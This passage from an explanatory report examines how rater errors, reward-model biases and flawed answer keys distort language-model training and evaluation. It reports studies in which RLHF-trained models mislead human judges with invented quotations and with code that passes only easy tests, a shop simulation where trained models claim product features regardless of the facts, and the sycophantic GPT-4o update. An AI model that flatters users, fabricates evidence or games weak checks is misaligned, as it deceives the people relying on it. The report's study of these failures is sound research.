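| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Greater length | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The researchers still cared much less than the public about the number of citations, and they marked answers down for irrelevant ones. Counting contradicting citations together with irrelevant ones probably doesn't explain the lower marks, since contradicting citations had no significant effect in Search Arena.

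Both groups could open the sources, so access can't explain the difference. The groups may have used the sources differently, but the two papers report how people voted and not how often they opened the sources.

The kind of question probably doesn't explain why citation counts mattered less in SciArena than in Search Arena either. In Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most for questions that called for analysis, and had no significant effect when people wanted practical instructions. Most SciArena questions ask for an explanation of a concept, the state of a field or its open problems, which is closer to analysis. If the kind of question were decisive, citation counts would matter more in SciArena.

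The raters' expertise is the explanation that best fits the results. The 102 researchers who supplied SciArena's initial votes had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers, and someone who knows a literature can often tell from an author and year that a citation is out of place. But other features of the study may also have contributed. The researchers had an hour of training, and the website removed most formatting from the answers. Both models worked from the same thirty retrieved passages, which left less room for one to cite much better sources than the other. Isolating the effect of expertise would require researchers and members of the public to rate the same answers under the same instructions.

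Longer answers also lost their advantage in the SciArena votes once Hou and colleagues took account of how much content each answer had that the other lacked. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for information. In the smaller dataset, however, length remained the strongest influence, at 21.4 points. Raters there also penalised answers whose citation numbers did not match the reference list, a fault they could see without opening any source.

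### What agreement between raters measures

Developers usually judge the quality of ratings by how often raters agree. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time. A second group, whose ratings OpenAI did not use for training, agreed about 77% of the time. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

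Agreement between raters varies widely in newer datasets. When three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the original visitor 68% of the time, excluding ties. In SciArena, a second researcher from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare.

Hwang and colleagues found that their experts agreed on only 55% of comparisons between scientific reports. Much of the disagreement involved ties, because the researchers counted a disagreement when only one of two experts called a tie. Under more lenient scoring, agreement was 82.9%. The paper describes this scoring as half-credit, but half-credit could add at most 22.5 percentage points, so these cases probably got full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons.

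Agreement also depends on what the raters are comparing. It rose substantially when the researchers kept only three systems of clearly different quality. Low agreement may therefore reflect similar answers rather than careless raters.

Experts also want different things from an answer. One expert ranked answers mostly by relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. These standards seem stable. When SciArena's researchers judged their own comparisons again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

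Raters who all rely on one approved source can agree on the same wrong verdict, and so can raters who all fall for the same persuasive answer. Suppose one of two answers is correct and each rater independently picks it with probability $a$. Two raters then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Two raters who independently mark answers as correct or incorrect will agree 82% of the time whether each is right 90% of the time or only 10% of the time.

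A majority vote makes errors even more likely to go unreported when most raters miss them. Hosking and colleagues collected four judgements of each answer and used the most common one, counting a two-two split as half an error. If each rater has a 30% chance of spotting a factual error, this procedure counts only about 22% of the errors. For the ordinary answers, the crowd reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate, which is close to that figure. The individual raters may therefore have noticed somewhat more errors than the combined figures suggest.

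Adding raters would not have helped. With eleven raters who each have the same 30% chance, a majority would catch only 8% of the errors. The labels would still look reliable. If one answer in five contained an error and raters never raised a false alarm, any two of them would agree 92% of the time. (What a reward model learns from such labels is a separate matter, treated next.)

### Experts, time and search tools

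Raters with relevant training can produce better labels, but asking people whether they are experts is a poor way to find such raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a test in which people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English were 68.5% accurate, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students with relevant training reached 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment website's question about expertise in English did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

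Experts also make fewer serious misjudgements on tasks that have no simple answer key. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd workers rated replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts typically judged the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% depends partly on how many crowd workers read each conversation, since a larger group is more likely to include one dissenter.

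*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people who sorted texts into categories. Crowd workers agreed with the study's other human coders less often than those coders agreed among themselves, even though the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to make it harder for the workers to hand the task to a chatbot. The crowd workers also disagreed more on ambiguous texts.

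Even published researchers make some doubtful choices. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 votes that the wider research community had cast on SciArena. They could not judge 17 because they did not know the subject. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

How well experts know the particular question also affects how they respond when a model disagrees with them. Hwang and colleagues had their experts judge reports on questions near their own field, then reports on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The experts later reviewed cases where a model judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant, and insisted on their own verdict in only 15% to 17% of them. They adopted the model's verdict more often on questions near their field, and called the difference a matter of opinion more often on their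 own topics. The experiment covered only 45 questions, and it can't establish which verdicts were better because relevance has no independent answer key.

The evidence about time is less direct, because none of these studies gave raters more time while keeping everything else the same. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments were told to search for facts, but they spent under three minutes on each pair and missed most of the factual errors. Telling raters to search is evidently not enough if their pay is based on only a short search.

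Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, set stricter rules. Raters had to use a search engine whenever a task involved checking facts. They could also consult language models, but could not let one make the decision. The researchers report that this protocol is supported by their ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. But the protocol also includes written guidance for each comparison, so the benefit may not come from searching alone.

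Raters who consult a language model may accept its mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers who saw a model's suggested labels tended to move towards them. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers leave open whether specialists would resist better. A rater who defers to the consulted model will approve an error if that model shares the misconception behind it.

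Hou and colleagues propose clearer rubrics for judging citations, and tools that show raters the key passages of a cited source. Raters could then check a citation faster, and see immediately if it was irrelevant, without the tool suggesting a verdict. They still would not see when a better source that the answer did not cite gives a different account.

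## What training does with the raters' mistakes

A reward model learns the raters' blind spots, including their tendency to overrate a confident tone. Reinforcement learning can then turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong one in the finished model.

### How a slight preference grows

A setting called β controls the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For any question, one set of answer probabilities gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state it in essentially this form:

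$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y) \; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero. The formula multiplies the probability of every other answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 for being correct and 1.5 for a confident tone. A confident wrong answer then scores 0.5 more than a hedged right one, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that raters pick the wrong answer 62% of the time. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by $e^{0.5/0.25}$, or about 7.4. A model that gave the right answer 80% of the time before training would then give the wrong one about 65% of the time.

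Raters favour the wrong answer by odds of 1.65 to 1, and training multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer by 1.65 raised to the power 1/β, which is 4 here. With β at 1 the factor would be 1.65, and with β at 0.1 it would be 148. A developer who lowers β to get more benefit from the sound part of the reward also strengthens the bias.

The same flawed reward can also improve accuracy. A confident right answer scores 2.5, more than either of the other two answers. Suppose the starting model gives the hedged right answer 70% of the time, the confident wrong one 20% and the confident right one 10%. After training, it gives the confident right answer 95% of the time, and its total accuracy has risen from 80% to over 96%. The flawed reward does damage on questions where the model has almost no chance of producing a confident right answer, or where the reward model can't recognise the right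 answer and gives it no credit. Questions about obscure facts are likely to meet both conditions.

The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training usually stops well short of it. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02, at which a reward gap of 0.5 would in theory multiply the odds by about 70 billion. The actual change after 600 training steps was far smaller, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

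*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. To a first approximation, training makes a model more likely to agree with a mistaken user if, among the answers the model gave before training, those that agree get a higher average reward than those that don't. The analysis assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, but experiments confirmed the direction of the change. It also traces the problem to the ratings themselves, so a reward model that fitted them better would not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that the reward model could also pick up shifts in the raters' own state, which training could amplify in the same way.

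### What reward models score highly

Real reward models penalise hedging, often by more than they reward correctness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on four sets of questions with known answers. They checked how often the right answer outscored a wrong one, then put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer and checked again. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drops ranged from 9.4 points, in an older model that was close to guessing even without the hedge, to 30.6.

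One of the five reward models led a public ranking at the time. It scored a flatly stated wrong answer above the hedged right answer 54% of the time on MMLU exam questions and 73% of the time on school mathematics. On the exam questions, adding the hedge to a wrong answer raised its score in only 2.4% of cases.

That model and two of the others belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose raters had to look facts up, so careful checking evidently doesn't prevent a model from penalizing hedging. This isn't very surprising, since a rater who has confirmed that two answers are both right has good reason to prefer the direct one. The problem is the size of the penalty, which can exceed the credit for being right.

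Fein and colleagues also took questions that each reward model got right and added a user's wrong suggestion to each question. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of such biases in preference data. They examined 2,500 comparisons from an earlier Skywork collection that had been used to train all four reward models they studied. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly these preferences, and the answers differed in no other way, training with β at 0.25 would multiply the odds of a structured answer by 13 and of a jargon-filled one by 2.

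The reward models exaggerated the preferences in their training data. The researchers used a language model to rewrite answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed, such as the amount of jargon or the vagueness of the claims. Three people judged each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature. Across five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices averaged −0.12, a mild dislike, while the correlation with the reward models' choices averaged +0.36. On jargon and on vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

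A reward model can therefore have a bias that its raters don't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon may work as a proxy for quality. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with expertise, so raters who choose the more knowledgeable answer will often choose the one with more jargon, even if they dislike jargon itself. For vagueness, they suggest instead that broad statements lose fewer comparisons because they are harder to prove wrong.

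In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* (2025), DeVilling makes the stronger claim that training on human feedback produces "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". The tests of reward models contradict this. When both answers to a school mathematics problem were of ordinary length and plainly stated, the four newer models in Fein and colleagues' study scored the right one higher 75% to 85% of the time. Truth does affect the reward, but tone or format can outweigh it.

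DeVilling points out that a well-calibrated model can still mislead its readers. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer as fact, it will mislead its readers 15 times. A reward that penalises hedging encourages a model to do this even when its probabilities are well calibrated.

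### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers have known for years that reward models favour long answers, and many now train against this bias. Fein and colleagues measured the result on mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer of about 171 words, then with the same right answer padded to 477 words. The older model they tested scored the right answer higher 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% of the time when it was padded. The newer models had the opposite bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI scored the right answer higher 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% when it was padded, so padding often made a right answer lose to a wrong one.

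Lamparth and colleagues tested how a length correction affects the finished model. They trained Llama 3.2, a small chat model with 3 billion parameters, against the top-ranked Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. They used three penalty sizes, including zero, and trained four models with each.

| | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
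| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models also became more confident and much less accurate. Their stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, so a developer who tested only MMLU would have missed the decline.

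Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them, and the reward model already scored unhedged answers highly. When training can no longer raise the reward by making answers longer, it makes them more confident instead. This explains the higher stated confidence well, but the 15-point fall in accuracy is harder to explain by tone alone. Shortening the answers may also have reduced accuracy in some other way.

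They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature. The same corrected reward model can succeed with one starting model and fail with another, because the two produce different answers for it to score. To find out whether a correction works, a developer has to train a model against the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to choose among that model's answers, and then measure features besides the one corrected. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none of the papers reported enough to show that the correction worked.

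Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponded to hedging. The average penalty for correct but hedged answers fell from 22.6 points to about zero, with no loss on a general test of reward models. The same technique failed for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra comparisons in which the losing answer had an exaggerated bias. The models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, with large improvements on vagueness and jargon, but it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists. These are mostly measurements of reward models, so they can't show how a chatbot trained with the retrained models would behave.

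### When the finished answers fool people

A biased reward might do little harm if people noticed the bad answers it produced. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice such answers. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then had three minutes to judge whether a reading answer was correct, or ten minutes to judge a program.

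For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, and the other on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest official tests, to imitate the quick tests that people wrote when checking code.

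| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. The judges kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They also earned more for correct verdicts.

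Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant, and some switched from defending one choice to defending the other. After training, they were consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of figures on the British and American economies. The judge accepted the answer, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Some of the trained model's programs were wrong and harder to read but passed every test a judge wrote.

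The most informative comparison is with models that Wen and colleagues trained on gold answers. Accuracy improved, and when these models were wrong they misled people far less often. The reinforcement learning itself was therefore working properly, and the flaw was in the reward. Human judgement wasn't at fault as such, since people had also supplied the gold answers to the reading questions: three to five readers for each, with no time limit. But they had settled those answers in advance, so a persuasive argument for the wrong choice earned the model nothing. (An answer key has problems of its own, such as a scoring rule that rewards guessing.)

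Giving the original judges all the time they wanted did not produce a reward that protected later readers. The reward model may be unable to learn from such judgements how to check an argument against a long passage, and may instead learn what a good argument looks like. The study used small models that are now old and covered only two tasks, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is in current chatbots.

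### Saying what pleases when the facts are unknown

A model might give more wrong answers after training because it has lost knowledge of the facts, or because its answers no longer depend on them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth.

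Their main experiment simulates a shop where a customer wants a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see only the price. The assistant has a table of features, which may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or leave the entry blank. The researchers compared models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The figures are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

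| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To see whether the model still registered the facts, the researchers put the same point to it as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability $p$ it gave to the claim being true. They compared this with the claim $y$ it made to the customer, coded 1 for true and 0 for false:

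$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |\,\text{correlation}(p, y)\,|$$

An index of 0 means that the model's claims follow its internal probabilities exactly, and an index of 1 means they are unrelated. A model that systematically lied would also score near 0, because its claims would follow the probabilities in reverse. Training raised the index by 0.285. It changed the model's claims much more than its internal probabilities, so the model had mostly kept the information and stopped reporting it.

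Customers' ratings went up at the same time. More than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top score, an increase of 48%. Yet replies that were literally true but misleading did more harm after training. Each one lowered the value customers got from their purchase by 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.49 before. Such replies are especially hard for a rater to catch because every statement in them is true.

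The shop is close to a worst case because customers rated the assistant before they could find out what they had bought, and a single pleasing claim decided the rating. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the same training raised the rate of each form of misleading language by only 8 to 10 percentage points. A language model identified the misleading language, and it agreed with the human majority 70% to 90% of the time.

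OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, it is uncertain how much the button-based reward contributed.

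Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it followed the users' judgement over the testers'. A trial that measures whether people like a model can miss the same problems as a reward that measures whether they like its answers. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

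Training on feedback doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the models trained without a length penalty were as accurate on TriviaQA as the model they started from, and no more confident. But that starting model was already a chat model, so any effect may already have occurred during its earlier training. Together, the experiments suggest that accuracy falls most when raters can't see the relevant fact and one particular answer would please them.

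### Political lean from labels about truth

To avoid any problems caused by ratings of overall quality, a developer might train a reward model only on statements labelled true or false. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* and found that the resulting models also had a political lean.

Researchers trained reward models of three sizes on each of four sets of labelled statements: scientific facts, facts about people and things drawn from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and very obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair containing one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of training set and model size, the left-leaning statements got the higher average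 score, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data also tended to score the left-leaning statements higher.

The lean was still there when the researchers removed political content, the simplest explanation for it, from the labels before training. They had found that such content made up about 2% of the set on misconceptions and less than 1% of the others.

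Writing style was another possible explanation for the lean. If false statements and conservative ones both used "not" more often, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that counts short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean for the statements written by language models, so style may explain the lean in that set. For the other three sets, its results had no clear relation to those of the full reward models.

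In the truth-trained models, the leftward lean was strongest on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Scientific facts don't settle those questions, so they can't be the main reason for the lean. They may still contribute on topics where they favour one side, such as whether humans are warming the climate.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which issues are politically charged. Text about science and fact-checking may also tend to express certain political views, so a reward model that learns to favour the language of reliable sources could come to favour those views as well, even on questions of value. The test may also be biased, since GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements and may have made one side's sound more factual. The researchers do not settle on a cause. They also trained no chatbots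 with these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much of the political lean would appear in a finished product.

### When people choose what the next model learns from

Ratings can shape a model even without a reward model. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on it. People who post a chatbot's better answers online make a similar selection.

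Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this repeats. In each round a model produces several outputs, a person picks one with a probability that depends on its appeal $r$, and the next model trains only on the picks. When the number of options is large, each round changes the probability of an output as follows:

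$$P_{t+1}(y) = P_t(y) \; \frac{e^{\,r(y)}}{\text{average of } e^{\,r} \text{ under } P_t}$$

After $t$ rounds of selection, the original probability of $y$ is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\,t\,r(y)}$. Reinforcement learning with β equal to $1/t$ gives the same result. Four rounds of selection multiply the odds of the confident wrong answer over the hedged right one by 7.4, as training with β at 0.25 did. This happens even if the next model is trained without access to anyone's preferences and the people making the selections don't know they are training anything.

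Fewer options slow the process. If people choose between only two answers each time, the wrong answer's share rises from 20% to 39% in four rounds, compared with 65% when they choose among many. With two answers, the share still passes half in the sixth round. If there is no other text in the training data, the most appealing outputs eventually replace everything else.

Adding some of the original data in every round limits the damage. For example, if the wrong answer has a 20% share of the original text, and that text makes up half of each round's training data, the wrong answer's share settles at about 32% when there are many options to choose from. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained on such a mixture stays within a bounded distance of the original data. Their experiments used artificial data and small images, so they are weaker evidence than the proof.

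They assumed that people's tastes stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes drift towards whatever the model produces, as they might if readers came to expect confident answers. Without original data, the output that takes over may not be the one people would have liked best at the start. Any output with a large enough early lead, both in the model and in people's tastes, can take over completely. With enough original data in each round, the system always ends in the same state, wherever it starts.

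The original data partly determines which state that is. In the washing machine example, every reference page had copied the manufacturer's misprint. A developer who mixed those pages into each round would keep the model from drifting with its users' tastes, but would also keep training it on the wrong answer about the drain hose.

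## Answer keys and scoring rules

A developer can set the right answers in advance and reward a model for matching them instead of for pleasing raters. When Wen and colleagues did this, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often. But people still have to write the reference answers and decide how much to penalize a wrong reply and whether to give credit for "I don't know."

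### Who writes the key

SimpleQA is a test of factual recall that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made the answer key. A paid trainer wrote a short question with a single answer that would not change, and linked a web page that supported the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' pages came from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions.

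Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of them. The next most common source, with 410, was Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans of films, games and television series. Requiring two websites doesn't guarantee two independent sources, since one site may have copied the other.

The rule is stricter in FACTS Parametric, a test described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), where Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer. The test is meant to measure how well models recall facts that probably appeared in their pretraining data, which most likely includes Wikipedia. But if Wikipedia is wrong, the answer key is wrong too, and a model that gives the correct answer it learned elsewhere loses the point.

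Students gathered the exam questions and answers for MMLU from free websites. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, used a language model to write the 6,000 questions in its AA-Omniscience test from authoritative sources.

### Matching a reply to the key

A program can grade a multiple-choice test just by comparing letters. Short written answers are harder to grade because a correct reply may use different words from the answer key. For *PEDANTS* (2024), crowd workers followed written rules about what should count as correct when they reviewed replies that had failed a word-for-word comparison. Two people checked 6,626 of these replies and disagreed about 12.1% of them.

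Language models now do much of the grading. SimpleQA uses a ChatGPT model to compare each reply with the gold answer and mark the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge about two. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses four model judges and accepts a grade only when at least three agree. A panel like this can catch one judge's error in comparing a reply with the gold answer, but not an error in the gold answer itself, because all four judges receive the same one.

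Numeric answers need their own scoring rule. The gold answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and SimpleQA's judge, instructed to check every significant figure, rejected 8,333. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned-up version of the test, replaced such answers with ranges, so anything from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

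### What audits found

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts checked, in order, whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option. They traced questions to their original sources where they could.

"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology the figure was 57%, and the answer key was wrong for about a third of the questions. One such answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of these mistakes probably arose when somebody used a program to copy the questions from a textbook's website and the answers became misaligned. In other cases, the correct answer is disputed. Our World in Data seems to support the key on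 how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, but a Transparency International survey contradicts it.

The worst results come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a harder test that specialists around the world wrote because leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used one of those systems and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%, or 25% when it counted experts' disagreements in a way closer to FutureHouse's.

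The review was part of the problem. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

The exam's creators also wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and selecting for these raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models used for screening can correctly answer 80% of the questions. They are marked wrong on 19 of the 95 sound questions and on all five with wrong keys, even where they give the true answer. Five of the 24 questions in the exam, or 21%, then have wrong keys. If the models could correctly answer only 10% of the questions, the error rate would rise only slightly, to 5.5%. So the better the screening models are, the more carefully someone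 needs to check the questions they fail.

SimpleQA used a milder form of this selection, keeping a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. To estimate the error rate, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 questions. After excluding mistakes by the judge and the trainer, they found problems with 2.8% of the questions. For example, Wikipedia and History.com gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. This check would miss any mistake that all three trainers had taken from the same page.

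Haas and colleagues' later audit used search-equipped models as well as the original links. Of the 1,218 questions left after earlier steps, they removed 101 that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, then 44 whose numerical answers varied too much between sources. The total, 12%, is four times OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a question with conflicting sources may still have a correct answer key, and because the earlier steps had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong.

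Removing disputed questions makes the key more reliable, but the test no longer covers points on which sources disagree. In the washing machine example, an auditor who noticed the forum posts would remove the question about the drain hose. A model could then get a perfect score and still tell owners to use the wrong port.

### What a wrong key does to scores and to training

Suppose 5 of the 100 answers in a test's key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A second model correctly answers only 91 of the 95 questions whose keyed answers are right, but it has also learned the 5 wrong answers, perhaps because the key leaked into its training data. It scores 96% and ranks first.

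Gema and colleagues found signs that something like this happens. Models usually did worse on MMLU's flawed questions, as they should, but in professional law and formal logic they did about as well or better. The researchers take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the key. (On some flawed questions a model can also match the key honestly, for example when two options are right and it picks the one listed.)

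They also report that rankings changed when they dropped the flawed questions. On virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the largest Llama 3.1 model by 60% to 57% on the full set, but trailed it by 91% to 93% on the sound questions. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, so Llama's two-point lead amounts to a single question. The large rise in both scores is much better evidence that the flawed questions distorted the results than the change in order is.

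In training, an answer that matches the key typically gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. Suppose the key contains a common misconception, and a model gives that misconception 10% of the time and the true answer 90% of the time. Under the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, with β at 0.25, training to the ideal end point would multiply the odds of the misconception by $e^{4}$, or about 55, and the model would then give it 86% of the time.

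If the answer key contains a random misprint that the model never produces, none of the model's answers to that question earn a reward, and training on that question changes nothing. Wrong keys should therefore do the most harm when they match mistakes the model already tends to make.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Even a perfect answer key can encourage false statements if the scoring rule is poor. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score however small $p$ is, even for a stranger's birthday, where $p$ is about 1/365.

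Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that reward guessing are a main reason why models still invent facts after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its grading scale may still put "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers. The first admits ignorance on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and gets four right, so it scores 64, and a developer who picks models by score would choose it even though it made 36 false statements.

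Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it in the question, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > t(1-p)$. The term $pt$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$p > t$$

For $t = 0.75$, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper misprints it as 2, but a deduction of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds. A model that is 80% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by giving it, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. In the example, the cautious model keeps its 60 points, and the guesser falls to 64 − 108 = −44.

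Some tests that appear to discourage guessing do so only weakly. SimpleQA's main score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $a$ the number attempted and $N$ the number of questions, the F-score is $2c/(N+a)$. An extra guess with probability $p$ of being correct adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $p$ is more than half the current F-score. A model scoring 40% should therefore guess whenever it is more than 20% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole of this kind and suggest using a fixed penalty instead.

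The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. The table shows how four models from 2025, now old, score under two different penalties, using results that Haas and colleagues published for the models without web search.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, losing 1 point per error | Score, losing 3 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
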